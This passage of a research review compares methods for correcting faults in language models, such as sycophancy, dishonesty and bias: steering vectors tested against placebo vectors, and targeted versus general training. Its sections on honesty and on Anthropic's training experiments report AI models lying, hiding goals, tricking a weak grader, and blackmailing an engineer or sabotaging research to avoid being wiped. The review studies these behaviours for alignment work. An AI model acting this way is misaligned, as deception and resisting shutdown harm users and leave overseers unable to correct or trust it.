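The side effects are also hard to foresee. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. The similarity in direction between two behaviours' vectors explained at most 23% of the interference. Side effects also depend on which behaviour is steered. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method cut Llama 3.3 70B's score on a general knowledge test by 16 points when it steered for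 honesty, but largely preserved the model's abilities when it steered for compassion.

A single safety test is not enough to catch such effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) studied vectors that researchers add during fine-tuning so that the model picks up less of a bad trait from the data. Steering against sycophancy changed other safety measures only modestly, but in every model at least one benchmark improved while another got worse, so a researcher using only one benchmark could have found either an improvement or a decline.

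Siu and colleagues did not test prompting or fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether steering causes more collateral damage than those methods. Prompting also has side effects, such as the colder replies from GPT-6-Astra. The field mostly lacks a benchmark that combines AxBench's range of methods with SteeringSafety's safety tests. Yang, Jiang and colleagues came closest, but the target in their study was still a concept to insert.

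### From inserting concepts to correcting faults

A model can meet AxBench's requirements by mentioning baseball in every reply, but overcoming sycophancy requires it to disagree with users who are wrong and agree with those who are right. A vector that pushes towards disagreement everywhere could score well on a concept benchmark while making the model useless. A fair test of sycophancy therefore needs matched questions on which the user is correct.

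The benchmarks that include bad behaviour mostly measure how well a method produces it. Success at making a model more sycophantic is weak evidence about making it less so, and Bas and Novak cite earlier work in which models moved more easily in one direction than in the other. Which method works better may also depend on the direction. Developers train assistants not to deceive people, which helps a prompt that asks for honesty but hinders one that asks for deception. A steering vector for deception may get around that training. If so, comparisons on evil and deceptive traits understate what prompting can do for alignment.

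*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses a more relevant measure, the share of correct answers that a model abandons when a user challenges them. It compares steering in different parts of the network with a system prompt telling the model to stay truthful. Steering some parts worked less well than steering others, and occasionally did worse than the baseline. But the prompt didn't tell the model to stand firm under pressure, so a better prompt might have changed the comparison.

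LLM judges can also score replies wrongly. Jørgensen and Hansen found replies that clearly matched the topic but had received a zero for it. Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 replies, and their ratings ranked five methods in the same order as the LLM judge did. Prompting was not one of the five, so the check doesn't show whether the judge scores prompted and steered text by the same standard. Judging alignment is harder still because the judge has to determine whether the user was right.

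Nearly all the models in these comparisons have fewer than 10 billion weights. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies seldom give outsiders, so independent researchers can't repeat the tests on a model like GPT-6-Astra. In AxBench, prompting scored almost 50% higher on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one, while LoRA scored slightly lower. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but larger models generally follow instructions better, so a specialised method that narrowly beats prompting on a small model may well lose to it on a large one.

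## Experiments comparing targeted with general training

A developer who trains a model, instead of prompting or steering it, has to choose between examples that target one failure, such as sycophancy, and examples of good conduct in general. Hardly anyone has compared the two on equal terms, but several teams, most of them connected with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have run experiments relevant to this choice.

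### Near and far tests

Whether targeted or general training looks better can depend on the test. A near test closely resembles the training examples, while a far test differs from them in subject, format or the fault being tested. Suppose the examples show an assistant defending correct arithmetic answers against a doubtful user. New arithmetic questions would be a near test, and history questions would be a somewhat farther one. Checking whether the model admits a mistake in its own code would be a much farther test.

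Marcus and colleagues found a similar divide in psychotherapy, where treatments differed on the symptoms they targeted but not on secondary outcomes. The divide also appears in research on lie detection, where researchers at Anthropic found that their trained detectors barely beat simple prompts on unfamiliar kinds of lie, and that larger models with only a prompt often did better.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose narrow training leaves a model failing in 2% of situations like the near test and 20% of all others, while general training leaves it failing in 6% and 12%. If a share p of the situations that the model meets in use resemble the near test, the overall failure rates are:

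narrow: 2p + 20(1 − p)

general: 6p + 12(1 − p)

Narrow training has the lower failure rate only if p is above two thirds, but a researcher who ran only the near test would choose it whatever the value of p. Developers seldom know p. The calculation also treats all failures as equally bad, although a rare failure in an unfamiliar situation may do the most harm.

### General honesty training

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study by Wang and colleagues, who tested ways of getting dishonest models to tell the truth. They used five settings in which a model makes statements it apparently believes to be false. In three of them, researchers had trained the model to lie.

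The general honesty data covered many kinds of deception. In one example, a system prompt tells the model to pose as a child development expert and play down parents' worries. The user asks whether the model is designed to dismiss serious concerns, and in the honest answer, the model admits that it is. In other examples, a model admits to deception in an earlier reply.

Fine-tuning on this kind of data and using prompts that encourage honesty worked best. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a short summary of the study, reports that general honesty training raised the honesty rate from 27% to 65%. Training only on examples of owning up raised the average rate from 27% to 52%.

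The training on owning up didn't cover the subjects that the models were lying about. A model that had learned to lie about one fact became less likely to lie about it after training on honest answers about other things, so honesty training can clearly work on tests far from its training data. But because the training data differed from all five settings, the results don't show how well targeted training would have worked. Training a model to be honest in one of the settings would probably have worked very well there and might have carried over to the other four. Only a direct comparison could show whether it carried over less well than general training.

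Models trained to lie are also awkward test subjects. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) showed that such models often fail the basic requirement of verifiably believing the opposite of what they say. A model that has learned to repeat a falsehood may have come to believe it. If so, its false answers are mistakes, and a change in how often it gives them tells us little about honesty.

### What training on confessions has shown

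Several teams have trained models specifically to report their own bad behaviour, which is narrower than general honesty training. Li, Phuong and Tan trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and to admit them when asked. The models then also admitted to hidden goals in much harder tests, where they had reasons to conceal those goals. This looks like a clear case of narrow training generalising to situations very different from those it covered.

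In a variant of the experiment, however, training the models only to give honest reports, and not to make the mistakes first, had almost no effect on later tests. The untrained model had already given honest reports in every training situation, so there was no dishonesty to correct.

Drawing on this, a researcher in the group behind Anthropic's honesty study argues that honesty training carries over to new situations, but only if it includes situations in which the model would otherwise have lied. Training a model to say that elephants are larger than mice won't make it more honest, because it would have said so anyway. If he is right, training on a broad set of examples of good behaviour may do nothing to correct a fault that the model wouldn't have shown in any of them.

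Wang and colleagues also tested a more specialised method. They gave the model a marked section of its reply for honest statements only, hoping that it would tell the truth there even when it lied elsewhere. They tried training the model to write that section in a distinctive style. They also tried training it to lie in its ordinary replies while telling the truth about the same things in the honest section. No version did better than training the assistant to be more honest in general and then asking for the honest section when the model was used. Many component studies of therapy have likewise found that an added ingredient made no detectable difference.

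Researchers at OpenAI have had more encouraging results with confessions. During ordinary training, they sometimes asked the model to report on its own conduct and rewarded accurate reports. The reports improved, even in situations unlike the training. But the model had confessed fairly well from the start, and the team found no deliberate omissions in the faulty reports from before or after training. The Anthropic researcher therefore suspects that the training made the reports more thorough, not more honest. Members of the OpenAI team accept that this may be true but think honesty may also have improved. In one of their experiments, a model learned to trick a weak grader and still came to confess reliably that it had done so. They did not repeat that experiment without the confession training, so they can't say how much that training contributed to the model's candour.

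Confession training may also have side effects, because it alters the same weights that the model uses for everything else. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a way to avoid this by training the honest reporter only in a LoRA, which stays off while the model does its ordinary work. Training the reporter therefore cannot change the model's ordinary replies, which also means it cannot make them more honest.

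### Models that nobody built to lie

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies models that already give false answers, rather than models that researchers made to lie. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. When users ask about these subjects, the Qwen3 models often refuse or answer falsely. But they sometimes answer correctly, so they must contain at least some of the facts.

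The researchers had a language model write 960 questions on twelve such subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used ten of these to choose the settings for each method and the other 90 for the test. A model will usually do a little better by luck the second time it answers its worst questions. The researchers also retested the unmodified models on the same questions, so this gave no method an unfair advantage. An LLM judge then checked the answers against a list of more than 1,500 facts.

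Four of the methods they compared are relevant here:

- a system prompt that asks for honesty or accuracy, chosen from five candidates
- sixteen worked examples, placed before the question, of the model answering unrelated questions truthfully
- fine-tuning on general honesty data in the same formats as Wang and colleagues'
- steering with a vector for truthfulness

Nearly every method in the study helped, though none eliminated false answers. Worked examples and general honesty training were among the most reliable, ahead of the honesty prompt and steering. In the smaller of the two main models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, honesty training raised the share of facts recovered from 26% to 73%. These figures pool ten answers to each question. A fact that appears correctly in one answer and is missing from the other nine still counts as recovered, so a user who asked only once would learn much less.

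Some of the improvement came from material that had little to do with honesty. Answers also became notably more honest when the researchers replaced the truthful worked examples with random conversations, and fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and replies, helped too. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that these methods may work mainly by weakening the censorship. Alpaca was not designed to tempt a model to lie, so this result is a partial exception to the rule that training must include situations where the model would have lied. The content of the training still mattered, since honesty data worked better than Alpaca, and training on Alpaca's questions with replies written by a DeepSeek model made the answers less honest.

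None of the methods used data on the censored subjects. Casademunt and colleagues had good reason to leave it out, because they wanted to show that the facts came from the model's own knowledge and not from the training. But this means that their experiment didn't compare general honesty training with targeted training either. A researcher could do so by training one copy of a model on its own truthful answers about six of the subjects, giving another copy general honesty training of the same length, and testing both on the other six.

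The ten tuning questions were also too few to choose settings with much confidence. The larger model did best when told to be completely honest, and the smaller one when told to be a neutral encyclopedia. The models may differ in this way, but the result could easily be luck. Worked examples also succeeded in three much larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1. The researchers did not try fine-tuning or steering on those models because of their size, so it is unclear whether general honesty training would work as well there.

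### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) came closest to directly comparing narrow and broader training. They wanted to correct a fault that Anthropic had found in Claude 4. In one test, the model handles a company's email, learns that a man is about to wipe the model, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. It can then blackmail him or accept being wiped. Other tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

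Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on thousands of invented cases much like the tests, in which the assistant resists the temptation to misbehave. They then improved the answers by giving the model additional instructions about acting openly and within the rules as it wrote them, and deleted those instructions before training. The new answers gave ethical reasons for resisting the temptation, while the earlier ones had often just ignored it.

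In their other main dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. For example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much automated defences should do without human approval. Claude discusses the risks but says the people responsible for the grid should set the limit.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
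| Cases like the test, good actions only | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasons | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

On this near test, training on the advice data matched the best narrow training with about 1/28 as much text. On the far test, an older version of Anthropic's automated audit that checks for many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training on cases like those in the near test had not reduced misalignment on separate audits.

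The same pattern appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experimental models are better evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues also warn that narrow training can hide a wider fault. Blackmail in a test was a useful sign that something was wrong with the model more generally, and if training removes only the blackmail, the developer loses that sign. They still recommend direct training for faults that really are narrow, such as a weakness to one trick for getting round a model's safeguards.

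### The missing rival

The broader and narrower datasets differed in more than breadth, so breadth alone may not explain why the broader one worked better. After Claude wrote each piece of advice for the broader dataset, another copy of Claude reread it alongside Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave and why, and rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misalignment rate rose from about 1% to 19%, hardly better than with no training. They describe no such rewriting for the narrower dataset, whose cases resembled the test.

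Without rewriting, the rate was 19% after training on the advice data and 3% after training on the cases with ethical reasons. Narrow training therefore did better on the near test, although it used far more text and somewhat different instructions. A fair comparison would set the advice data against the same amount of text about cases like the test, with answers rewritten in the same way. Training on that text might well match the advice data on the near test, but nobody knows how it would do on the audit.

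The advice data was also less general than it seems, because it aimed at much the same fault as the narrow training, but in a different kind of situation. To produce it, the researchers gave a model a summary of the problem, which was that Claude would take extreme action to advance its interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. The dilemmas were based on those principles.

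Kutasov and colleagues' documents about the constitution were a better example of general training. They imitated ordinary web pages, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and included stories about AIs that behave well, though not specifically about blackmail. The researchers tried these stories partly because Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had another name, which fits the hypothesis that good behaviour depends partly on the trained assistant character. They hoped the stories would lead the model to predict better behaviour from AIs in general.

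A large set of these documents with an emphasis on stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This model started at 65% because it had much less previous training, so the result can't be compared with the fall from 22% to 1%. It does show that general training can reduce a fault the documents never mention, but that this takes a lot of text. One collection of more than 300 million tokens still left a blackmail rate of 25%.

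Researchers at Anthropic do not all agree that this kind of training generalises reliably. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December, Lindsey (2026) said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was judging from Anthropic's experience, not reporting an experiment that compared two kinds of training. His view is compatible with most of what Kutasov and colleagues found. They tried many datasets and highlighted the ones that generalised surprisingly well, so their best results are not typical of alignment training. Even after training on the constitution, their models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, which suggests that the models had learned about Claude's character without fully adopting it.

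Lindsey was also thinking of a harder test, which is how a model behaves in situations that nobody anticipated. He mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Researchers choose their far tests in advance, so a model that passes all of them may still fail in a situation they didn't include.

### Targeted training that carried over

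Training aimed at one failure does not always generalise badly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on one of ten failures each, such as deception or sycophancy. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour, checked the results and tried again. As in Siu and colleagues' steering benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved.

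The agents achieved between 26% and 96% of the possible improvement, depending on the failure. Their best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For sycophancy, nearly all the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and the agents used steering to produce cleaner answers for this training.

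These results seem to conflict with those of Kutasov and colleagues, but the two studies' training was narrow in different ways. Each of Chen and colleagues' agents typically had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, which measured one failure in different ways, while Kutasov and colleagues' narrow data repeated a single kind of scenario. The problem with that data may therefore be that its situations were too much alike, not that it targeted one fault. Kutasov and colleagues support this with another experiment, in which they added more varied system prompts and descriptions of unneeded software tools to training conversations about harmful requests. The users' requests stayed the same, yet the model improved faster on the blackmail tests and others like them.

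The two teams' tests of generalization also differed in how far they were from the training. A new deception benchmark is farther from the training than the old ones, but not as far as a test for a different fault. A model given targeted training could pass the new deception benchmark and still fail a test for another fault.

Anthropic also reports a comparison between targeted training and its own general training. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, it found a set of just over 2,000 training examples that achieved 65% of the possible improvement in safety scores. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, achieved 72%. Anthropic estimates that the targeted training was about 15,000 times more efficient.

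The comparison is biased in favour of the small dataset, however. The agent tried more than 50 solutions to raise safety scores, while Anthropic's full training has to prepare a model for many situations that no benchmark covers. The gains from the constitution documents had lasted through further safety training, but the researchers did not check whether the small dataset's gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

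## Steering tested against random and shuffled vectors

Adding any vector to a model's activations disturbs the model, which may be why even random vectors reduced sycophancy somewhat in Kelkar and colleagues' experiment. To measure how much of a vector's effect comes from its content, researchers compare it with placebo vectors that should lack that content, adding them in the same way at the same layer.

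### Four kinds of placebo

The simplest placebo is a vector of random numbers, rescaled to the same length as the real steering vector. If the real vector changes behaviour more than the placebo does, its length can't fully explain its effect.

Outperforming a random vector is an easy test for a steering vector to pass. Activations consist of thousands of numbers, and in so many dimensions a random vector is nearly always close to perpendicular to the steering vector. Their cosine is therefore close to 0, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. The random vector may also push the model in a direction to which the later layers barely respond.

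A stricter placebo is a random vector limited to the few directions in which a model's activations vary much more than in most others. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) made such placebos by combining the top eight directions in random proportions. A steering vector that beats these placebos must do more than push the model along those directions.

Shuffling the labels gives an even stricter placebo. For each pair of answers that CAA uses, the researcher tosses a coin to decide which one to treat as sycophantic, then calculates the average difference as usual. The placebo uses the same questions, answers and arithmetic as the real vector, so a difference between the two vectors should be due to the labels.

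All three placebos can have the same length as the real vector and still be a weaker dose. For small changes, the off-target KL of a steering vector is roughly

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

Here v is the vector scaled to length 1, c is the strength, and F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to a push in each direction. Suppose vᵀFv is 0.08 for the real vector and 0.02 for a random one. At equal strength, the random vector shifts the model's outputs a quarter as much, so it needs twice the strength to give an equal dose. Without that correction, the real vector could have a larger effect just because its dose was larger.

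The strictest tests therefore match placebo vectors to the real one on off-target KL, adjusting each placebo's strength until it disturbs the outputs on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. If the real vector still changes the target behaviour more, general disruption of that size can't explain the difference. The match holds only for the kind of prompts used to make it. Because matching changes a vector's strength but not its direction, it works with both random and shuffled vectors.

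### Settings frozen before the test

Raj tested CAA against three of these placebos in four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, on seven behaviours including sycophancy, refusal, making things up and resisting shutdown. Raj built the vectors from one part of the data, chose a layer and strength for each using a second part, then froze those settings and tested the vectors on a third. Raj also limited how far the chosen strength could lower the model's scores on three tests of ability.

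This produced 109 settings, some meant to increase a behaviour and some to reduce it. Each test question offered two answers, and the gain was the average rise in the probability of the intended one. The mean gain was 0.124, enough to raise that probability from 50% to 62.4%. It was 0.125 on the data used to choose the settings, so choosing them this way barely inflated the results.

Raj then compared each setting with 20 placebos of each kind. The last column below gives the share of settings in which the real vector beat at least 19 of its 20 placebos.

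| Placebo | Mean gain from placebo | Advantage of real vector | Settings where real vector clearly won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 0.123 | 96.3% |
| Shuffled labels, equal length | 0.001 | 0.123 | 72.5% |
| Random, equal off-target KL | 0.003 | 0.120 | 84.4% |

A vector no better than its placebos would beat them this clearly less than one time in ten, so the real vectors' content mattered in most settings. But the placebos had larger individual effects than their near-zero averages suggest. The shuffled vectors had almost no effect on average, yet in Llama 3.1 the real vector clearly beat them in only 53% of settings. Some shuffled vectors must have pushed the model strongly towards the behaviour and others strongly away from it, so their effects cancelled out.

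Averaging over both aims can also hide a general effect of disruption. Suppose any disruption makes a model 3 points less sycophantic. A random vector would then score +0.03 when the aim is to reduce sycophancy and −0.03 when the aim is to increase it, which averages to zero. The last column avoids this problem by comparing real and placebo vectors with the same aim.

Raj's shuffled placebos were matched only on length, and the placebos matched on off-target KL were random, so no placebo was both shuffled and KL-matched. About 5% of the attempts to match KL failed, mostly in one model, Mistral.

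Raj used the placebos only with two-choice questions, and the real vectors did not always affect free replies in the same way. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy in free replies was 2.29 without steering, 2.77 with the vector and 1.35 with its reverse. But the vector for making things up and its reverse both raised that behaviour, from 1.86 to about 2.08, which suggests that steering in either direction disrupted the model.

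### A placebo that contains the ingredient

Luo and colleagues ran a stricter audit on one vector, which was meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. They preregistered the audit, fixing their tests and thresholds before they saw the results. They made three kinds of placebo vectors, 320 of each, and matched every placebo to the real vector on off-target KL. They then measured how strongly the model favoured the truthful answer over the sycophantic one on 128 questions. The real vector raised this score by 4.23.

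| Placebo | Effect that 5% of placebos exceeded | Placebos that beat the real vector | Placebos with a cosine of at least 0.5 to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random within main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The real vector beat every random vector of either kind, but four of the 320 shuffled vectors beat it. The p-value for the shuffled vectors was (4 + 1) / (320 + 1) = 0.0156, above the 0.01 threshold, so the real vector failed that test. It would have passed if only two shuffled vectors had beaten it.

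Luo and colleagues then looked at the four shuffled vectors that had done better. Each was very similar to the real one, with a cosine similarity between 0.80 and 0.93, so shuffling the labels had not removed the information it was supposed to remove.

This can happen in the extreme case where 100 pairs of answers all differ in exactly the same way. Coin tosses rarely split 100 pairs evenly. If 55 pairs keep their labels and 45 swap them, the average difference is (55 − 45) / 100, or a tenth, of the real vector, and it points the same way. When the researcher scales it up to match the real vector's dose, the result is exactly the real vector. If 45 pairs keep their labels and 55 swap them, the result is its exact opposite.

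Real pairs also differ in ways they don't share, so usually only part of the real vector comes back. Luo and colleagues estimated how much with a ratio:

A = √mean((dᵢ · u)²) / √mean(‖dᵢ‖²)

Here dᵢ is the difference in activations for pair i, ‖dᵢ‖ is its length, and u is the real vector scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the real vector, and the denominator measures the whole difference. A is 1 if all pairs differ in the same way, and close to 0 if most of each difference is specific to that pair.

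A predicts how widely the shuffled vectors' cosines spread around zero. Averaging over n shuffled pairs shrinks both the part along the real vector and the rest by a factor of √n, so n cancels out of their ratio. Using more examples therefore doesn't reduce the real vector's share of the shuffled vectors. For the vector in the audit, the formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.606, and the measured value was 0.577. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, so the leak was substantial in every case.

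When A is high, the examples agree on what distinguishes a sycophantic answer. Researchers usually want that agreement, but it also makes shuffled vectors a worse placebo, because they can retain some of the real direction. A therapy control has a similar fault when the therapist ends up suggesting some exposure. Such leakage probably also explains why Raj's shuffled vectors had no effect on average but were individually hard to beat.

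The p-value is still valid despite the leak. The test shows whether the true labels work better than nearly all other ways of labelling the pairs, including some that are mostly right by luck. Testing whether the vector works better than one with no information about sycophancy requires a different comparison.

### Why failing the audit does not mean no effect

Reversing the real vector changed Qwen3-14B's score by −3.90, almost equal and opposite to the original effect, so the vector was not simply disrupting the model. Random vectors raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real vector's effect. By the arithmetic used earlier for fine-tuning, about a quarter of the real vector's effect is non-specific and the rest depends on its direction.

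The audit could also miss vectors that work. Luo and colleagues built artificial vectors with a known cosine to the direction that raises the truthfulness score fastest. Those with a cosine of 0.15, about the same as the real vector's, raised the score by 3.94 on average, but too few of them beat 95% of each kind of placebo to count as a detection. Only vectors with a cosine of 0.20 met that standard.

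A second part of the audit required steering to help even on the questions where it helped least. The real vector failed this test against all three kinds of placebo. The seventh-worst of its 128 changes was a fall of 1.50, which suggests that the vector made some answers worse. But nobody had checked how good a vector would have to be to pass, so the failure is hard to interpret.

A steering vector can pass the full audit. In tests with more evenly balanced shuffles, a vector for continuing English text in French passed in both Qwen and a DeepSeek model, and one against toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. However, all three passes depend on the assumption that labels within a pair are interchangeable when the vector has no real content, and they would not hold if that assumption were slightly wrong.

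Beating random vectors shows that a steering direction matters, but not that it is the model's own representation of sycophancy. When Luo and colleagues sorted all 960 placebos by their cosine to the real vector, those with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85%. Many vectors would therefore beat the random placebos comfortably, including some that point mostly in other directions. The analysis covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, and they did it after seeing the audit's results.

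### When random vectors work as well

In some experiments, control vectors worked nearly as well as the learned ones. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B away from four families of bias, such as relying on stereotypes or choosing whichever option comes first. In its main result, steering reduced bias by 26% to 32%. An appendix compares the learned vectors with 100 random ones of equal length, using 50 questions for each family of bias.

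The learned and random vectors had almost the same effect. For biases of judgement in Llama, for example, the learned vector lowered the share of biased answers by 12.1 percentage points and random vectors lowered it by 11.1. None of the eight comparisons showed a significant difference, and on average the random vectors had about 94% of the learned vectors' effect. Vectors at right angles to the learned ones did about as well. A vector for one family of bias reduced that family by 14 points on average and the other families by 13.

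Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these results fit a general effect of disturbing the model. They also argue that the learned vectors capture something about bias, because those vectors "consistently" did better, by 1.6% overall. Their table does not show a consistent advantage, since random vectors did better in three of the eight comparisons. With only 50 questions each, the tests could have missed a small advantage, but most of the effect seems to be non-specific.

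The steering strength may explain this result. In an early check, steering at a strength of 1 or more left the models unable to answer any of ten very easy questions, such as naming the capital of France. Huang and colleagues ran the placebo comparison at a strength of 1.5. In a later check, Qwen still answered about 60% of questions correctly at strengths near 2, so the damage depended on the layer and the model. A badly disrupted model may stop giving biased answers because it can no longer give sensible ones, and at high strength a random vector could cause this as well as a learned one. Comparing the vectors at several lower strengths would show whether the learned ones have an advantage before the model breaks down.

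Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, did vary the dose. They steered a 32-billion-weight model, OLMo 3.1, to write stories with more or fewer social events, meaning events that change the relations between characters. They wrote 100 stories for each condition at six strengths, and used one random vector as a control. These were the changes in the share of social events, in percentage points, at the two highest strengths:

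| Vector | Second-highest strength | Highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Towards social events | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Away from social events | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Random | −6.6 | −7.8 |

The random vector made the stories less social, so the choice of baseline affects which direction looks easier to steer. Compared with no steering, the model seems easier to push away from social events than towards them. But relative to the random vector at the second-highest strength, the learned vector had a larger effect towards social events (+23.7 points) than away from them (−17.8 points). The learned vector clearly did more than the random one in both directions. With only one random vector, though, it is unclear whether most random vectors would make the stories less social or this one happened to.

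Jung and colleagues also tried steering Gemma in a pilot. At higher strengths, the learned vector and its reverse both reduced social events, and the writing became incoherent. If they had not tested the reversed vector, they could have mistaken the drop in social events for successful steering.

In other studies, random vectors have done very little. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. With a randomly chosen plane, five of six models refused requests about as often as before, and the sixth changed erratically and often wrote nonsense. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reports that random vectors did not change how often a model declined to answer.

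These results may differ partly because researchers measured different behaviours. A model has to produce a particular kind of reply to refuse a request, and random damage will seldom cause that. But random damage might easily interrupt a bias or stop a model from echoing a user's opinion. If so, placebo vectors are especially important for testing interventions meant to remove a fault, which include most uses of steering in alignment. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of behaviour at matched doses.

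### Whether vectors track meanings or labels

Comparing a successful vector with random ones is also a poor way to find out what it contains. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested a vector meant to make a model perform a particular task. In Qwen, this vector scored 0.544 and a random vector of equal length scored 0.175, but three other non-random vectors scored between 0.612 and 0.665, so the effect was not specific to the intended task. In Llama, the intended vector did have a selective effect.

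A steering vector can outperform random and shuffled vectors simply because of the format of the questions. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about whether a piece of behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. In the examples, option A was always "taboo", B was "normal" and C was "expected". A vector that pushes a model from "taboo" towards "expected" might therefore represent the idea of expected behaviour, or only a preference for C over A.

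To test whether each vector tracked meaning or letters, the researchers kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters. If "expected" moves from option C to option A, a vector that tracks meaning should now favour A, while one that tracks letters should still favour C. Under the original assignment, steering moved the score by 4.63, which fits either explanation. Under five new assignments, it moved the models towards the original letters by 3.00 to 4.13. Its effect on the original meanings was always smaller, ranging from −0.97 to 2.18.

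Gao and colleagues had subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length from all of these figures, so a vector that mostly tracked letters had passed the usual placebo test. Shuffled labels would probably not have exposed it either, because shuffling breaks the vector's link to the letters as well as its link to the meanings.

Almost all of the letter effect came from a small part of the vector. Gao and colleagues found the directions that most affect the model's choice between option letters, then split each vector into a part along those directions and a remainder. The first part made up 15% of the vector's squared length and produced 96% of the letter effect. The effect almost vanished when they instead computed the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the options.

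Some vectors track meaning more than letters. In a fuller test that also changed the order of the options and replaced the letters with numbers, Qwen followed meaning more than letters, while Llama, Mistral and Gemma did the opposite. On another dataset, about whether actions are good or bad, the vectors followed meaning under all five new assignments. Raj's results are also harder to explain by letters, because the score there followed an answer's meaning whichever letter it had.

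Luo and colleagues may have found a similar problem with their vectors against sycophancy. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right, then scored two models' answers in two ways. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering raised the score when the user was wrong, which is the result most studies would report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score too much when the user was right. Those vectors seem to have made the models disagree with users in general.

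One possible reason is that the vectors partly represent a tendency to say no, because in the examples used to build them, the non-sycophantic answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes". However, when three people rated the models' free-form replies, the DeepSeek model corrected mistaken users about 17 percentage points more often with steering, without clearly doing worse when the user was right. Qwen's replies hardly changed.

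Gao and colleagues also applied published CAA vectors to two Llama 2 models and found that two-choice questions and free replies could lead to opposite conclusions. The refusal vector had a large effect on two-choice questions but did not increase refusals in free replies. The sycophancy vector did not increase sycophancy on two-choice questions but clearly increased it in free replies. A researcher who used placebo vectors only with two-choice questions would have learned little about how either vector affects conversation.

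More carefully chosen examples can keep some of this unwanted content out of a vector. To study when models decline to answer, Itai and colleagues built vectors from pairs of nearly identical questions. For instance, one question asked when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out, and its partner left out the year, so it could refer to more than one film. They also built vectors in the more common way, from separate datasets of questions that a model should and should not answer. Those datasets also differ in topic and style, and the vectors built from them had smaller effects.

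## Prompts and training data tested against neutral counterparts

Prompts and training data need placebos for the same reason steering vectors do. Almost any extra instruction may change a model's answers, and almost any further training may weaken a habit it learned earlier. To measure these effects, a researcher can build a neutral prompt or dataset that matches the real one in length, format, subject and number of training steps but lacks the active content.

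One way to make a neutral counterpart is to replace the active content with something unrelated. To test a system prompt that warns against flattery, for example, a researcher could swap the warning for an equally long sentence about date formats and leave the rest unchanged. Another way is to keep the content but attach it to the wrong examples, much as label shuffling does for vectors. Mismatched data keeps the vocabulary and style of the original, but it may also confuse the model, so a treatment might beat it only because the treatment is less confusing.

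### Asking for bad behaviour during training

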